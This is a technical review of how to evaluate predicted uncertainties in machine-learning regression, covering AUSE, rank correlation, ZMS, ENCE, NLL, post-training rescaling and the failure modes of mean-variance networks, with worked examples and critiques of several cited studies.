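Pernot strongly advises against using the oracle as a reference for variances. When errors are random draws, even correct variances score worse than the oracle, by an amount that depends on the data. With Gaussian noise of constant size, the correct variance has an AUSE of about 0.57, the same as a random order. The oracle also depends only on the errors, so comparing variances with it cannot detect uncertainties that are too large or too small.

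Pernot's alternative is a probabilistic curve, which uses the same simulation as the reference for the correlation. Pernot keeps the stated uncertainties, draws artificial errors from them, computes the sparsification curve, and averages the curves from about 500 repeats. The repeats also give a 95% band around the average. If the model's curve stays inside the band, the model's errors look like random draws with the stated standard deviations.

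Root mean square error is used here because a draw with standard deviation u has an average square of u², whatever the shape of the distribution. On a large data set, the reference curve is therefore the root mean square of the remaining uncertainties. The mean absolute error depends on the shape, so a curve based on it changes with the assumed distribution. Pernot tried five distributions, from uniform to very heavy-tailed, and the five root mean square curves coincided. Dividing each curve by its starting value also makes the mean absolute curves coincide, but it removes the information about size.

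The band around the curve still depends on the assumed shape of the error distribution. In the 2023 primer, Pernot tested the method on synthetic sets of 5,000 points. It detected uncertainties that were shuffled, random numbers close to a constant, or all twice as large as they should have been. It also wrongly flagged a set with correct uncertainties and heavy-tailed errors, but no longer did so when the simulation used the heavy-tailed distribution.

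A random forest on the diffusion data gave uncertainties that were too large by a factor of about √2, an error that comparison with the oracle does not detect. Pernot added up the distances between the model's curve and the probabilistic curve at 100 steps and got 9.5, where 95% of simulated data sets give a total below 1.1. Dividing every uncertainty by √2 reduced the total to 0.77, below its new limit of 0.83. The distance to the oracle did not change, because dividing all the uncertainties by the same number does not change their order.

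Pernot's objection is right for checking whether the variances are correct. The oracle is still useful for comparing two sets of variances for the same predictions, because the errors and the oracle are then identical and the set with the lower AUSE gives the better order. The oracle also makes more sense for a stored volume, where the errors are fixed. In other cases, AUSE needs a simulated reference as much as a correlation does.

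### A published case against rank correlation

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues concluded that Spearman's coefficient is generally unsuitable for evaluating uncertainties, and they advise researchers to use AUSE instead. They tested four measures on synthetic data with one input, using an ensemble of five networks and an energy-based model, which learns the whole distribution of the output. Each test set had 1,000 points, and Spearman's coefficient was close to zero in almost every test.

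The AUSE and Spearman coefficient that their preprint reports for the ensemble on one data set cannot both be right. The data set has two branches, y = 0.5 ± cos(2πx), with noise of standard deviation 0.05. The ensemble can predict only one peak, so it predicts the middle, and its absolute error is close to |cos(2πx)|. A variance output can learn this error very well because it is almost a fixed function of x. The published AUSE is 0.0071, compared with about 0.44 for a random order, so the ensemble's variances rank the errors almost perfectly. The Spearman coefficient should therefore be above 0.9, but the published value is −0.042, which means almost no rank correlation.

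The data with varying noise allow a more exact check, because the true standard deviation is known to be 0.4|cos(1.5πx)|. Over the range of x used, |cos| has a mean of 2/π and a mean square of 1/2, so its standard deviation is 0.48 times its mean. The formula for Gaussian errors then gives a Pearson correlation of 0.50 between the true standard deviation and the absolute error. Numerical integration gives a rank correlation of about 0.53. The published value for the true distribution is 0.028, and the sampling error with 1,000 points is only about 0.02, which is too small to explain the difference.

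The paper's other measures are consistent with the stated noise. The NLL of the true distribution should average 1.419 + log 0.4 − log 2, or −0.19, and the published value of −0.15 is within sampling error. The AUSE of the true standard deviations should be about 0.21, compared with about 0.65 for a random order, and the paper reports 0.23. So the data and the uncertainties appear to be as described, and the mistake is most likely in the calculation of the rank correlation.

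Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues noticed that the coefficient was large, in absolute terms, for small test sets and shrank towards zero as the sets grew. They offer a different explanation, that some points have similar uncertainties and very different errors. Such points do exist, and they are why the coefficient is 0.53 and not 1. But a larger test set contains the same mixture of points, so the coefficient should settle near 0.53.

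A common programming mistake would produce this whole pattern, although this is only a guess. Many sorting functions return the items' original positions, listed in sorted order, and these are easy to confuse with the items' ranks. Correlating two such lists of positions gives a high value only if the same point often occupies the same place in both sorted lists. That happens fairly often with eight points and hardly ever with a thousand, even when the two orders are very similar. In the six-point example, if a file lists the points with uncertainties in the order 0.4, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, the mistake turns a coefficient of 0.77 into −0.31. The paper defines rank correctly, so a mistake like this would be in the code.

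The same conflict appears elsewhere in their results. On data with a gap in the training inputs, the energy-based model has an AUSE of 1.39. An AUSE that high requires the average error to rise as the most uncertain points are removed, so the ranking by uncertainty must largely reverse the ranking by error, yet the reported rank correlation is 0.007. On stereo images, where a network estimates how far each pixel shifts between the two cameras, the average rank correlations are all between 0.0006 and 0.004, while AUSE is between 0.10 and 0.16.

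These experiments therefore give no reason to abandon Spearman's coefficient, and they don't show that AUSE is easier to interpret. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues acknowledge that AUSE can show which of two models is better but not how good either one is. The more useful lesson is to compute both measures. They need not agree closely, but if one is near-perfect and the other is zero, that is a reason to check the code.

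### Images and volumes

The points in an image or volume are not independent, so sampling error may not be negligible even when there are many of them. Large-scale patterns such as brightness can also dominate the correlation. Researchers process the variance and error maps in several ways before correlating them, and each changes what the coefficient measures.

Blurring can greatly increase the measured correlation. In *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, Giannakopoulos, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict an interval for each pixel of an MRI scan that another network had rebuilt from a fraction of the usual measurements. They used the width of the interval as the uncertainty, and blurred both the uncertainty map and the error map with a Gaussian filter two pixels wide before correlating them. For brain scans rebuilt from a quarter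 of the measurements, the Pearson correlation was 0.91 with the blur and 0.39 without it.

The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the uncertainties are poor. A filter of that width reduces independent pixel noise about as much as averaging 50 pixels. If the pixel errors were independent Gaussian draws, a correct uncertainty map that scored 0.39 before blurring would score about 0.95 afterwards. The blurred figure measures whether the uncertainty is high in the right areas, so it isn't comparable with the unblurred coefficients in other papers. It can still be used to compare methods within the study, where a simpler method that predicts the absolute error directly scored 0.69 on the same scans with the same blur.

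Blurring hides small misplacements. If the uncertainty map misses a thin structure by two pixels, the blurred maps will still overlap. Such misses matter in a stored volume, where the feature at risk may be a bridge only a few points wide between two vortices.

Correlating within patches is meant to stop large-scale patterns from dominating. Giannakopoulos and colleagues divided each image into 100 patches, computed the coefficient within each and averaged the results, which gave 0.96 with the blur and 0.84 without. The 0.84 is oddly high, above even the limit of 0.80 for independent Gaussian errors. If pixel noise lowers the coefficient for the whole image to 0.39, it should lower the coefficient within a patch at least as much, because the uncertainty usually varies less there. The errors of neighbouring pixels may be far from independent, or the calculation may have correlated the patch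 averages with each other, but these are guesses.

Even when it works as intended, a patchwise coefficient does not measure whether the uncertainty identifies the patch with the largest errors, which a radiologist deciding where to look may want to know. Its highest attainable value is also lower, because the uncertainty varies less within a patch than across the image. Reporting the whole-image coefficient alongside the patchwise one avoids both problems.

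Brightness is a more stubborn difficulty. In the MRI study, the networks' outputs are multiples of the pixel values in the rebuilt image, so dark pixels get narrow intervals by design. If errors are also small in dark areas, some of the correlation needs no knowledge of where the reconstruction went wrong. A partial correlation can remove this contribution. With s as the signal strength, u as the uncertainty and e as the absolute error, it combines three ordinary rank correlations:

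$$\rho_{ue\mid s}=\frac{\rho_{ue}-\rho_{us}\,\rho_{es}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{us}^2)(1-\rho_{es}^2)}}$$

Samra, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Image Fidelity Is Not Field Fidelity*, applied this to the solar corona, the Sun's thin outer atmosphere. They trained ten networks to reconstruct the corona's density from simulated images and used the spread of the ten predictions as the uncertainty. Dim regions have less influence on the images, so a network could easily be both wrong and uncertain there. With noise-free images, the rank correlation between spread and error and the partial correlation controlling for dimness were both 0.76, so dimness explained almost none of the relationship. With noisy images, the rank correlation was 0.57. Dimness had a correlation of 0.62 with spread and 0.41 with error, and controlling for it reduced the 0.57 to 0.45.

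The effect of dimness varied with distance from the Sun's centre. Removing it barely changed the noisy result at 1.33 solar radii, from 0.59 to 0.58, but halved the result at 1.89 radii, from 0.41 to 0.20. The pooled value of 0.45 does not show that, in the outer region, the spread adds only a little to what the dimness already indicates.

A partial correlation can also understate how useful the variance is. If the errors really are larger in dim regions, a variance that is larger there is correct, but the partial correlation leaves this out because it measures only what the variance adds to knowledge of the signal strength. The ordinary coefficient matters more to a user who doesn't know the signal strength, and here a user couldn't know it, because Samra and colleagues calculated the dimness from the true density and temperature.

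Maps also need a different bootstrap, because drawing single pixels treats neighbours as independent and makes the interval too narrow. Samra and colleagues cut their volume into 30 slices by longitude and drew whole slices 2,000 times. Their interval for the coefficient of 0.57 was 0.52 to 0.61, roughly a third wider than it would be for the same number of independent points. Even this is probably too narrow, since adjacent slices resemble each other, and it covers only one simulated corona. For a stored volume, anyone can compute the error at every point, so the coefficient has no sampling error. The remaining uncertainty is how much the coefficient would change if the network were trained again from a different random start, which can be measured only by retraining it.

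## Checking the size of the variance

The six points used to illustrate rank correlation had predicted uncertainties of 0.1 to 0.6 and absolute errors of 0.05, 0.30, 0.10, 0.20, 0.90 and 0.35. Multiplying every uncertainty by ten leaves their order unchanged, so the rank correlation stays at 0.77 and AUSE stays at 0.13. But the uncertainties are now far too large, with a predicted standard deviation of 5 for the biggest error, 0.90.

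The simplest check of size, the average ratio of squared error to stated variance, is called ZMS:

$$\text{ZMS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e_i^2}{u_i^2}$$

For the six points, the ratios are 0.25, 2.25, 0.11, 0.25, 3.24 and 0.34, and their mean, the ZMS, is 1.07. With uncertainties ten times larger, the ZMS falls to 0.011. The target ZMS is 1, whatever the shape of the error distribution. If every uncertainty is off by the same factor, the square root of the ZMS gives that factor, so a ZMS of 4 means the uncertainties are half as large as they should be.

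An older check compares the mean squared error of the whole data set with the mean stated variance. The result does not depend on which error belongs to which uncertainty. When Pernot shuffled the correct uncertainties of 5,000 synthetic points, the ratio of the two means stayed at 0.98, but the variance of the scaled errors rose to 53.8 because some large errors now had tiny uncertainties.

Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, applied both checks to the nine chemistry and materials data sets, and the results conflicted on five. On the molecular energies, the root mean square error was 26% above the root mean variance, yet ZMS was 0.97. A few very large uncertainties and errors can dominate the first comparison, whereas ZMS divides each error by its uncertainty, so a large uncertainty makes the scaled error smaller. Extreme scaled errors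 can still distort ZMS. In simulations with very heavy tails, the 95% bootstrap interval for ZMS contained 1 only 65% of the time, even though the variances were correct.

The target is also higher for small ensembles, because dividing by a variance estimated from a few members inflates the average. For n members and Gaussian errors, Pernot's formula gives a target of (n − 1)/(n − 3), which is 2 for an ensemble of five.

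These are the ZMS values for the five data sets whose rank correlations appeared earlier:

| Data and model | Rank correlation against its reference | ZMS | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perovskites, ridge regression | matches | 1.23 | 1.16 to 1.30 |
| Perovskites, Gaussian process | too low | 0.98 | 0.85 to 1.15 |
| Diffusion in solids, Gaussian process | too low | 0.85 | 0.78 to 0.93 |
| Diffusion in solids, random forest | too high | 0.96 | 0.87 to 1.11 |
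| Molecular energies, neural network ensemble | too low | 0.97 | 0.94 to 1.01 |

The ridge regression, the only one to pass on rank correlation, has uncertainties about 10% too small. Three of the four that failed on rank correlation pass on ZMS, although Pernot draws no conclusion about the Gaussian process on the perovskites because its scaled errors are so heavy-tailed.

### Three other measures of size

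ENCE, the expected normalised calibration error, compares errors with uncertainties in groups. Sort the points by stated uncertainty, split them into N bins with equal numbers of points, and compute the root mean variance (RMV) and root mean square error (RMSE) in each bin. Then

$$\text{ENCE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{|\text{RMV}_j-\text{RMSE}_j|}{\text{RMV}_j}$$

ENCE depends on the number of bins. For the six points it is 0.09 with one bin, 0.13 with two and 0.38 with three. It is also asymmetric, because it cannot exceed 1 when the uncertainties are too large but has no upper limit when they are too small.

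The miscalibration area assumes that the errors are Gaussian. For each probability p, let F(p) be the fraction of true values that fall inside the central interval that should contain a fraction p of them. The area is

$$A=\int_0^1|F(p)-p|\,dp$$

The miscalibration area is 0 for perfect agreement and at most 0.5. A non-zero area can mean that the variances are wrong or merely that the errors are not Gaussian. Because the area is an average over the whole data set, it can also be small when variances that are too large for some inputs offset variances that are too small for others.

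The NLL, which also serves as a training loss, can be written in terms of ZMS:

$$\text{NLL}=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\text{ZMS}+\overline{\log u^2}+\log 2\pi\bigr)$$

The bar denotes the mean over all points. A single NLL value means little because it depends on the units. For example, giving lengths in millimetres instead of metres adds 6.9. Pernot points out that setting ZMS to 1 gives a reference value for the NLL. The NLL differs from this reference by (ZMS − 1)/2, so comparing the two gives no information beyond ZMS. The NLL is more useful for comparing two sets of variances for the same predictions.

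| Measure | Original uncertainties | Ten times larger | Ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| ZMS | 1.07 | 0.011 | 107 |
| ENCE, two bins | 0.13 | 0.90 | 8.9 |
| Miscalibration area | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| NLL (reference) | 0.25 (0.21) | 2.02 (2.52) | 51.1 (−2.09) |

A lower NLL is better when the errors are the same, but an NLL below its reference means that the uncertainties are too large on average, as in the middle column.

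### Similar uncertainties and similar inputs

Rasmussen and colleagues constructed an example in which mistakes cancel. They took correct Gaussian errors, enlarged those with small uncertainties by 25%, and shrank those with large uncertainties by 20%. The miscalibration area was 0.07 in each half of the data but close to zero overall. The mistakes cancel less completely in the ZMS, which would be about 1.56 in one half, 0.64 in the other and 1.10 overall.

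Calibration within groups is a stricter requirement, and it depends on how the groups are formed. Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, calls uncertainties consistent if ZMS is 1 among points with similar stated uncertainties, and adaptive if ZMS is 1 among points with similar inputs.

A constant uncertainty can be consistent without being adaptive. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for half of the inputs and 3 for the other half, and a model predicts a standard deviation of √5 (about 2.24) for every point. All the points have the same predicted uncertainty, so they form a single group. ZMS for that group is 1, so the model is consistent. But ZMS is 0.2 for the first half of the inputs and 1.8 for the second. ENCE cannot detect this difference when points are binned by predicted uncertainty.

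The molecular energies are a real but less clear-cut case. Pernot split them into 100 equal bins, computed ZMS with a 95% interval in each, and counted the bins whose interval contained 1, which should be about 95% of them. Binning by uncertainty gave 86%, with no major trend among the failures. Binning by molecular mass gave only 60%, and binning by the fraction of atoms other than carbon and hydrogen gave 62%. ZMS was around 0.5 for many of the lighter molecules, so their uncertainties were about 1.4 times too large.

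Pernot recommends at least 100 points per bin for this test's bootstrap intervals, and heavy-tailed errors can require 1,000. The result also depends on the choice of input feature, since a model can pass for one feature and fail for another. In a stored volume, the natural groups are regions, such as blocks of the grid, and each region usually has enough points to test.

### Four measures on the same chemical data

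Rasmussen and colleagues compared rank correlation, miscalibration area and NLL with a plot of RMSE against RMV, which they call error-based calibration. Each dot represents a bin of predictions with similar stated uncertainties. If the uncertainties are consistent with the errors, the dots lie on a line with slope 1 and intercept 0.

Most of their models predicted logP, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat compared with water. They trained nine random forests on between 100 and 150,000 molecules and tested each on 5,000 others, in bins of 250. They used the spread of the trees' predictions as the uncertainty. They also trained graph neural networks and based the uncertainty on a molecule's distance from its ten nearest training molecules, measured either in the network's last layer or in an earlier vector that describes the whole molecule. An evidential network instead predicted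 the energy needed to remove an electron from a metal complex.

| Model | R² of the line | Slope | Intercept | Rank correlation (simulated) | Miscalibration area | NLL (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 100 molecules | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.11 (0.19) | 0.05 | 1.73 (1.46) |
| Random forest, 150,000 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.14 (0.21) | 0.01 | 1.11 (1.09) |
| Graph network, 10,000, last layer | 0.31 | 1.12 | −0.05 | −0.04 (0.07) | 0.07 | 0.14 (0.17) |
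| Graph network, 150,000, last layer | 0.91 | 1.20 | −0.03 | 0.17 (0.24) | 0.03 | −0.50 (−0.51) |
| Graph network, 150,000, molecule vector | 0.85 | 1.85 | −0.13 | 0.23 (0.13) | 0.05 | −0.46 (−0.45) |
| Evidential network | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.41 (0.56) | 0.07 | 0.90 (0.89) |

The seven random forests trained on 1,000 or more molecules had miscalibration areas of at most 0.01, where 0 is perfect. But the plots showed that their small uncertainties were too small and their large ones too large. Only three of the seven passed a test of whether the scaled errors had a variance of 1, so even two measures of the uncertainties' average size led to different conclusions.

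For the graph network trained on 150,000 molecules, uncertainties based on distances between molecule vectors had the better rank correlation with the errors (0.23 against 0.17), but those based on distances in the last layer had the better NLL (−0.50 against −0.46). The predictions, and so the errors, were the same in both cases. The molecule vectors had the worse NLL because the uncertainties derived from them varied too little, as the slope of 1.85 shows.

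The evidential network had the highest rank correlation in the table, and its NLL almost matched the simulated value, but its large uncertainties were far too large. On the fitted line, a stated uncertainty of 2 eV corresponds to a typical error of only about 0.9 eV. The miscalibration area was high because the scaled errors were not Gaussian, not because the large uncertainties were overestimated.

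Rasmussen and colleagues conclude that the plot is the best of the four methods, and their results support this. But the fitted slope and intercept are not enough without the plot itself. The graph network trained on 10,000 molecules had a slope of 1.12 and an intercept of −0.05, both close to ideal, but its points were scattered so widely that the line meant little. The plot tests only consistency, though, so it would not reveal the problem with the light molecules.

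### Whether ENCE can be trusted

In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026) compared 13 measures on 16 real and 10 synthetic data sets, using ensembles of five networks. They then adjusted the uncertainties for the real data with four published methods. For nearly every combination of data set and method, at least one measure improved while another got worse. An author could therefore make almost any adjustment look successful by choosing which measure to report.

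Some of this conflict is unsurprising, because the measures include plain RMSE, which does not depend on the uncertainties. The more informative experiment started from simulated predictions with exactly correct variances and damaged them in four ways, by shrinking all standard deviations by 10%, scaling them by factors from 0.9 to 1.1, shifting the means, and distorting both means and standard deviations. A measure counted as detecting the damage if it worsened by at least 3%. ENCE and the coverage width-based criterion were the most dependable. The latter combines the width of the prediction intervals with a steep penalty if too few true values fall inside them. Wibbeke and colleagues recommend ENCE for general use, partly because the coverage width-based criterion checks only one confidence level and needs a penalty constant.

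They found the NLL largely insensitive to changes in the variance alone, probably in part because of the 3% threshold. Shrinking correct standard deviations by 10% raises the expected NLL by only 0.012, which is less than 3% of any score above 0.4, and the score depends on the units. The same change raises ZMS from 1 to 1.23, but they did not include ZMS in the benchmark. They also left out rank correlation because of the finding by Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues that probably rests on a calculation mistake.

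Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, gives the main reason for caution about ENCE, which is that it isn't zero even when every variance is correct. The RMSE of a finite bin varies by chance, and ENCE takes the absolute value of each gap, so the gaps cannot cancel. With k Gaussian errors per bin, the average relative gap is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi k}}$$

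For 5,000 points in 36 bins, this gives 4.8%, close to the 5% that Pernot found by simulation. For 1,000 points, it gives 5.6% with 10 bins and 6.9% with 15. An ENCE of 5% could therefore come from perfect variances or from slightly wrong ones.

Simulating the reference value works less well for ENCE than for rank correlation, because ENCE is much more sensitive to the shape of the error distribution. Replacing the Gaussian with a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom makes the gaps that arise by chance about 50% larger. For one of Pernot's nine data sets, the choice between these two distributions reversed the conclusion.

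Pernot's remedy is to compute ENCE for several numbers of bins, fit a line to the values against the square root of the number of bins, and extend the line to zero bins. The intercept should be zero if the uncertainties are consistent. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) advises keeping at least 30 points per bin and leaving out very small numbers of bins, where the relationship often isn't linear. For the molecular energies, the model's developers had reported an ENCE of about 5% with 15 bins. The intercept was 1.9%, which is small but clearly above zero.

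The two sets of findings are compatible. Wibbeke and colleagues tested whether ENCE rises when someone makes good variances worse, with the points and the number of bins fixed. Pernot asked whether a single ENCE value can show that variances are correct. ENCE can therefore be used to compare models on the same test set with the same bins, but a low value does not show that a model's variances are correct.

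ZMS with a bootstrap interval is the better test of average size, because its target does not depend on bins or on the shape of the errors. It needs to be reported with ZMS within groups or the plot of RMSE against RMV, because variances that are too large and too small can offset each other in the overall value. In the benchmark's second kind of damage, where factors range evenly from 0.9 to 1.1, overall ZMS would rise only to 1.01. The groups need to be large enough that chance does not hide the problem. Wibbeke and colleagues recommend at least 500 to 1,000 points in total for about 10 bins. The NLL can then help choose between variances for the same predictions. The miscalibration area adds little unless the errors are known to be Gaussian.

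### Rescaling after training

If the variances are wrong by a constant factor, the repair is simple. Multiplying every standard deviation by s divides ZMS by s², so the right factor is

$$s=\sqrt{\text{ZMS}}$$

This factor also minimises the NLL. For the six points with inflated uncertainties, s is 0.104, which brings the uncertainties back to about their original size. Except in a stored volume, the factor should come from data used for neither training nor the final test.

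One extreme error can distort the rescaling factor. If the error of 0.90 were 9.0, ZMS for the original six points would be 54.5, and rescaling would multiply every uncertainty by 7.4. Pernot warns that heavy tails can make this kind of rescaling unreliable for the same reason they make ZMS unreliable.

A single factor also cannot correct uncertainties that vary too much or too little. Rasmussen and colleagues suggest using the line from the plot:

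$$u_{\text{new}}=\text{slope}\times u+\text{intercept}$$

Applying the evidential network's slope of 0.27 and intercept of 0.35 would change stated uncertainties of 0.2 and 2 eV to 0.40 and 0.89 eV. Rasmussen and colleagues made a similar correction to the graph network whose uncertainties varied too little. They allowed a negative offset in the formula that turns distances into variances. The rank correlation stayed at 0.23, but the simulated value rose from 0.13 to 0.24, so the two closely matched.

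None of these repairs can correct a wrong ranking of the uncertainties, because they all preserve it. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method that fits a non-decreasing step function, can make different uncertainties equal but cannot reverse their order. After isotonic regression, the 13,885 molecular energies had only 138 distinct uncertainties. If the original uncertainties are unrelated to the errors, the best such repair makes them all nearly equal, and the result can pass every consistency test without indicating which predictions have large errors.

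The correction has to use information beyond the stated uncertainty to change the order. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Ho, Ortner and Wang, 2025) tested this on the forces that a pretrained network predicted for atoms in lithium chloride. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.386, and a single scale factor left it unchanged. Separate factors for four groups of atomic surroundings raised it to 0.420. A small neural network that chose a factor for each atom from a description of its surroundings raised it to 0.589. The small network goes well beyond rescaling, since it is a second model trained on known errors to predict where the first one goes wrong.

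## Penalties on networks that output a mean and a variance

Rescaling the variances cannot correct their order, so a mean-variance network has to learn a useful order during training. The Gaussian NLL does not guarantee that it will. A flexible network can lower this loss without limit on a finite training set, and the resulting variances may be useless on new data.

If the predicted mean passes exactly through a training point, the error there is zero and the loss reduces to its logarithmic term, ½ log σ². This is −2.3 at a variance of 0.01 and −6.9 at a variance of 0.000001. Each further hundredfold cut in the variance lowers the loss by another 2.3, so one such point can outweigh bad fits everywhere else.

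Large networks can often fit every training point exactly. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) explain that the variances then collapse at an accelerating rate, because the slope of the loss's logarithm term grows as the variance shrinks. The network still makes errors on new points, and if it predicts a standard deviation of 0.001, an error of 0.1 adds 5,000 to the loss.

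Collapse is mainly a danger for large networks with small or noisy training sets. A network that stores a simulation volume is at less risk because it is too small to fit every value, so most of its errors stay well away from zero. The error passes through zero wherever its sign changes, but the variance output of such a small network presumably can't form a narrow dip at each of those places.

### Structure explained as noise

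In the opposite failure, the mean stays flat and the predicted variance grows to account for the variation the mean missed. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023), in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, reproduced an example with 1,000 points from a sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4 and a noise standard deviation of 0.01. A mean-variance network never learned the curve properly, even with more training, although a similar network trained on squared error did. The correct solution would have a much lower average loss than a completely flat mean, about −4.1 against −0.8, but training did not reach it.

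One reason is that a large variance weakens the training signal for the mean. Another is that the loss has local minima. Sluijterman and colleagues show this with 100 points around 2 (standard deviation 0.5) and 100 points around 5 (standard deviation 0.1). The model fits a separate variance for each group but a single mean for both. A mean near 5 gives an average loss of −0.10. A mean near 2 gives a much higher loss, 0.70, but it is a local minimum because any small move away from it raises the loss.

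A model stuck at the worse minimum can still rank its errors well. It predicts standard deviations of about 0.5 for the first group and 3 for the second, and its errors are also larger in the second group.

### Two penalties and five regions

Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, mapped how both failures depend on the penalties. The work extends *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2024). They train one network for the mean and a separate one for the precision Λ, which is 1/σ², and penalise the sum of the squared weights in each. Either penalty could have any strength from zero to infinity, so they replace the two strengths with two numbers between 0 and 1:

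$$\rho\,\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\Lambda_i r_i^2-\log\Lambda_i\bigr]+(1-\rho)\bigl[\gamma\lVert\theta\rVert^2+(1-\gamma)\lVert\phi\rVert^2\bigr]$$

Here r is the training error, and θ and φ are the weights of the mean and precision networks. A larger ρ gives more importance to fitting the data and less to smoothness. A larger γ moves more of the penalty from the precision to the mean. At ρ = 1 there is no penalty, at γ = 1 only the mean has one, and at γ = 0 only the precision has one.

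Dividing by ρ gives the ordinary penalty strengths, α for the mean and β for the precision:

$$\alpha=\frac{(1-\rho)\gamma}{\rho},\qquad \beta=\frac{(1-\rho)(1-\gamma)}{\rho}$$

Wong-Toi and colleagues plot the trained networks on a square with ρ along one side and γ along the other. They call it a phase diagram, because the behaviour changes abruptly at some boundaries, as when water freezes. It has five regions:

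| Region | Where it lies | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flat | Small ρ | Almost constant | Almost constant |
| Flat mean | Larger ρ, penalty mostly on the mean | Misses the structure | Treats the structure as noise |
| Spiky variance | Very weak penalty on the precision | Fairly smooth | Follows each training error |
| Interpolating mean | Very weak penalty on the mean, or ρ near 1 | Passes close to every training point | Has almost no errors to learn from |
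| Stable | A narrow area between the others | Follows the main structure | Follows the real changes in noise |

When the predicted mean and variance are both flat, the variance can have the right average size, but it cannot be used to rank points by error. A flat mean with a flexible variance can give a good ranking, but the errors are larger than necessary. A spiky variance correlates almost perfectly with the training errors because it reproduces them, and if those errors come from random noise, it does not help predict the noise at new points. Users of a stored volume query the training points themselves, so reproducing the training errors would be ideal if it took little enough storage.

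### What the theory does and doesn't establish

To check that the regions don't depend on one architecture, Wong-Toi and colleagues replace the networks with arbitrary smooth functions and penalise their steepness instead of their weights. They call this a field theory, after similar methods in physics. With one input and evenly spread data, the best precision has to satisfy

$$\frac{\rho}{2}\bigl(r^2-\sigma^2\bigr)=2(1-\rho)(1-\gamma)\,\Lambda''$$

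where Λ″ is the curvature of the precision. If the penalty on the right is close to zero, σ² has to equal r² at every point, which produces the spiky variance. If it is very strong, the curvature has to be close to zero. The theory also requires the slope of Λ to be zero at both ends, so the right-hand side averages to zero over the whole range. The average stated variance then equals the average squared training error, however strong the penalty. In this idealised model, the precision penalty changes the pattern of the variance but not its average size on the training data. If the mean overfits, that average will be too small for new data.

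Wong-Toi and colleagues also prove that the loss has no lower limit if only the mean or only the precision is penalised. In their proof, the mean passes through every data point and the precision is a constant C. The penalty on the steepness of the mean is then fixed and the penalty on the precision is zero, but the logarithmic term, −(ρ/2) log C, falls without limit as C grows.

They conclude that both functions need a penalty, but the same construction gives a loss with no lower limit even when both have one. The mean's penalty still adds a fixed amount to the loss, and the constant precision still incurs no penalty. Their proof that a best solution exists also assumes fixed upper and lower limits on the precision, and the upper limit keeps the loss from falling forever even when only one function is penalised.

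So a limit on the overall level of the precision is what rules out unlimited collapse. Setting a small minimum variance imposes this limit in any network. In networks like theirs, where the precision goes through a softplus function, a weight penalty on the precision network also works if it includes the last layer's bias. The two penalties are still useful for controlling the shapes of the two functions, as the phase diagram shows.

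The problem also depends on a finite data set. If the loss averaged over fresh noise at every input, the squared error could never fall below the noise variance, and the precision that minimises the loss would be finite wherever there was noise.

### The search along one line

Wong-Toi and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 128 units on six small synthetic data sets and four standard real ones, which cover concrete strength, house prices, power plant output and yacht hull resistance. The synthetic sets had 64 training points each, and the real ones 204 to 6,379. They also modelled the solar flux in a climate simulation, with about 10 million training points. For the phase diagrams, they tried 22 values of each number and trained six networks at each setting.

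The same regions appeared in the same arrangement for every data set, but their boundaries differed. At some settings, networks that differed only in their random starting weights ended up in different regions, some overfitting and others underfitting, so a single trained network is weak evidence about a setting. The field theory's solutions were almost identical from run to run.

Searching the whole square is expensive, so they search only the diagonal ρ = 1 − γ, which should always cross the stable region. On this line the penalties are

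$$\alpha=\frac{(1-\rho)^2}{\rho},\qquad \beta=1-\rho$$

Both penalty weights are 0.5 when ρ is 0.5. At ρ = 0.9 they are 0.011 for the mean and 0.1 for the precision, and at ρ = 0.99 they are 0.0001 and 0.01. Increasing ρ along the line weakens both penalties, but the mean's much faster. On held-out data, the errors fell sharply as the networks entered the stable region and rose again beyond it.

### Testing their measure

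Wong-Toi and colleagues judge the variance by the average squared difference between the stated standard deviation s and the absolute error. If the errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, this average is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s-|r|)^2\bigr]=s^2-1.596\,s\,\sigma+\sigma^2$$

The score is lowest at s = 0.798σ, so it favours standard deviations that are 20% too small, which would give a ZMS of 1.57 instead of 1. The score also depends heavily on accuracy. It is 0.40 times the mean squared error when the standard deviations are correct, and equals the mean squared error when they are zero. Comparing the score with the mean squared error therefore gives a quick check for collapse.

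These are the held-out results, averaged over six runs, for the networks they chose on the diagonal. Their expected calibration error (ECE) is a different measure from ENCE. It appears to compare each quantile's level with the fraction of true values below the predicted quantile. If so, predicted standard deviations near zero give an ECE of about 0.25 when the errors are positive and negative equally often, and a higher ECE when they are not.

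| Data | Mean squared error | Score for the standard deviation | Ratio | ECE | ECE of an unpenalised ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sine | 0.797 | 0.797 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Concrete | 0.106 | 0.303 | 2.87 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Housing | 1.224 | 0.761 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Power | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Yacht | 0.0077 | 0.0076 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
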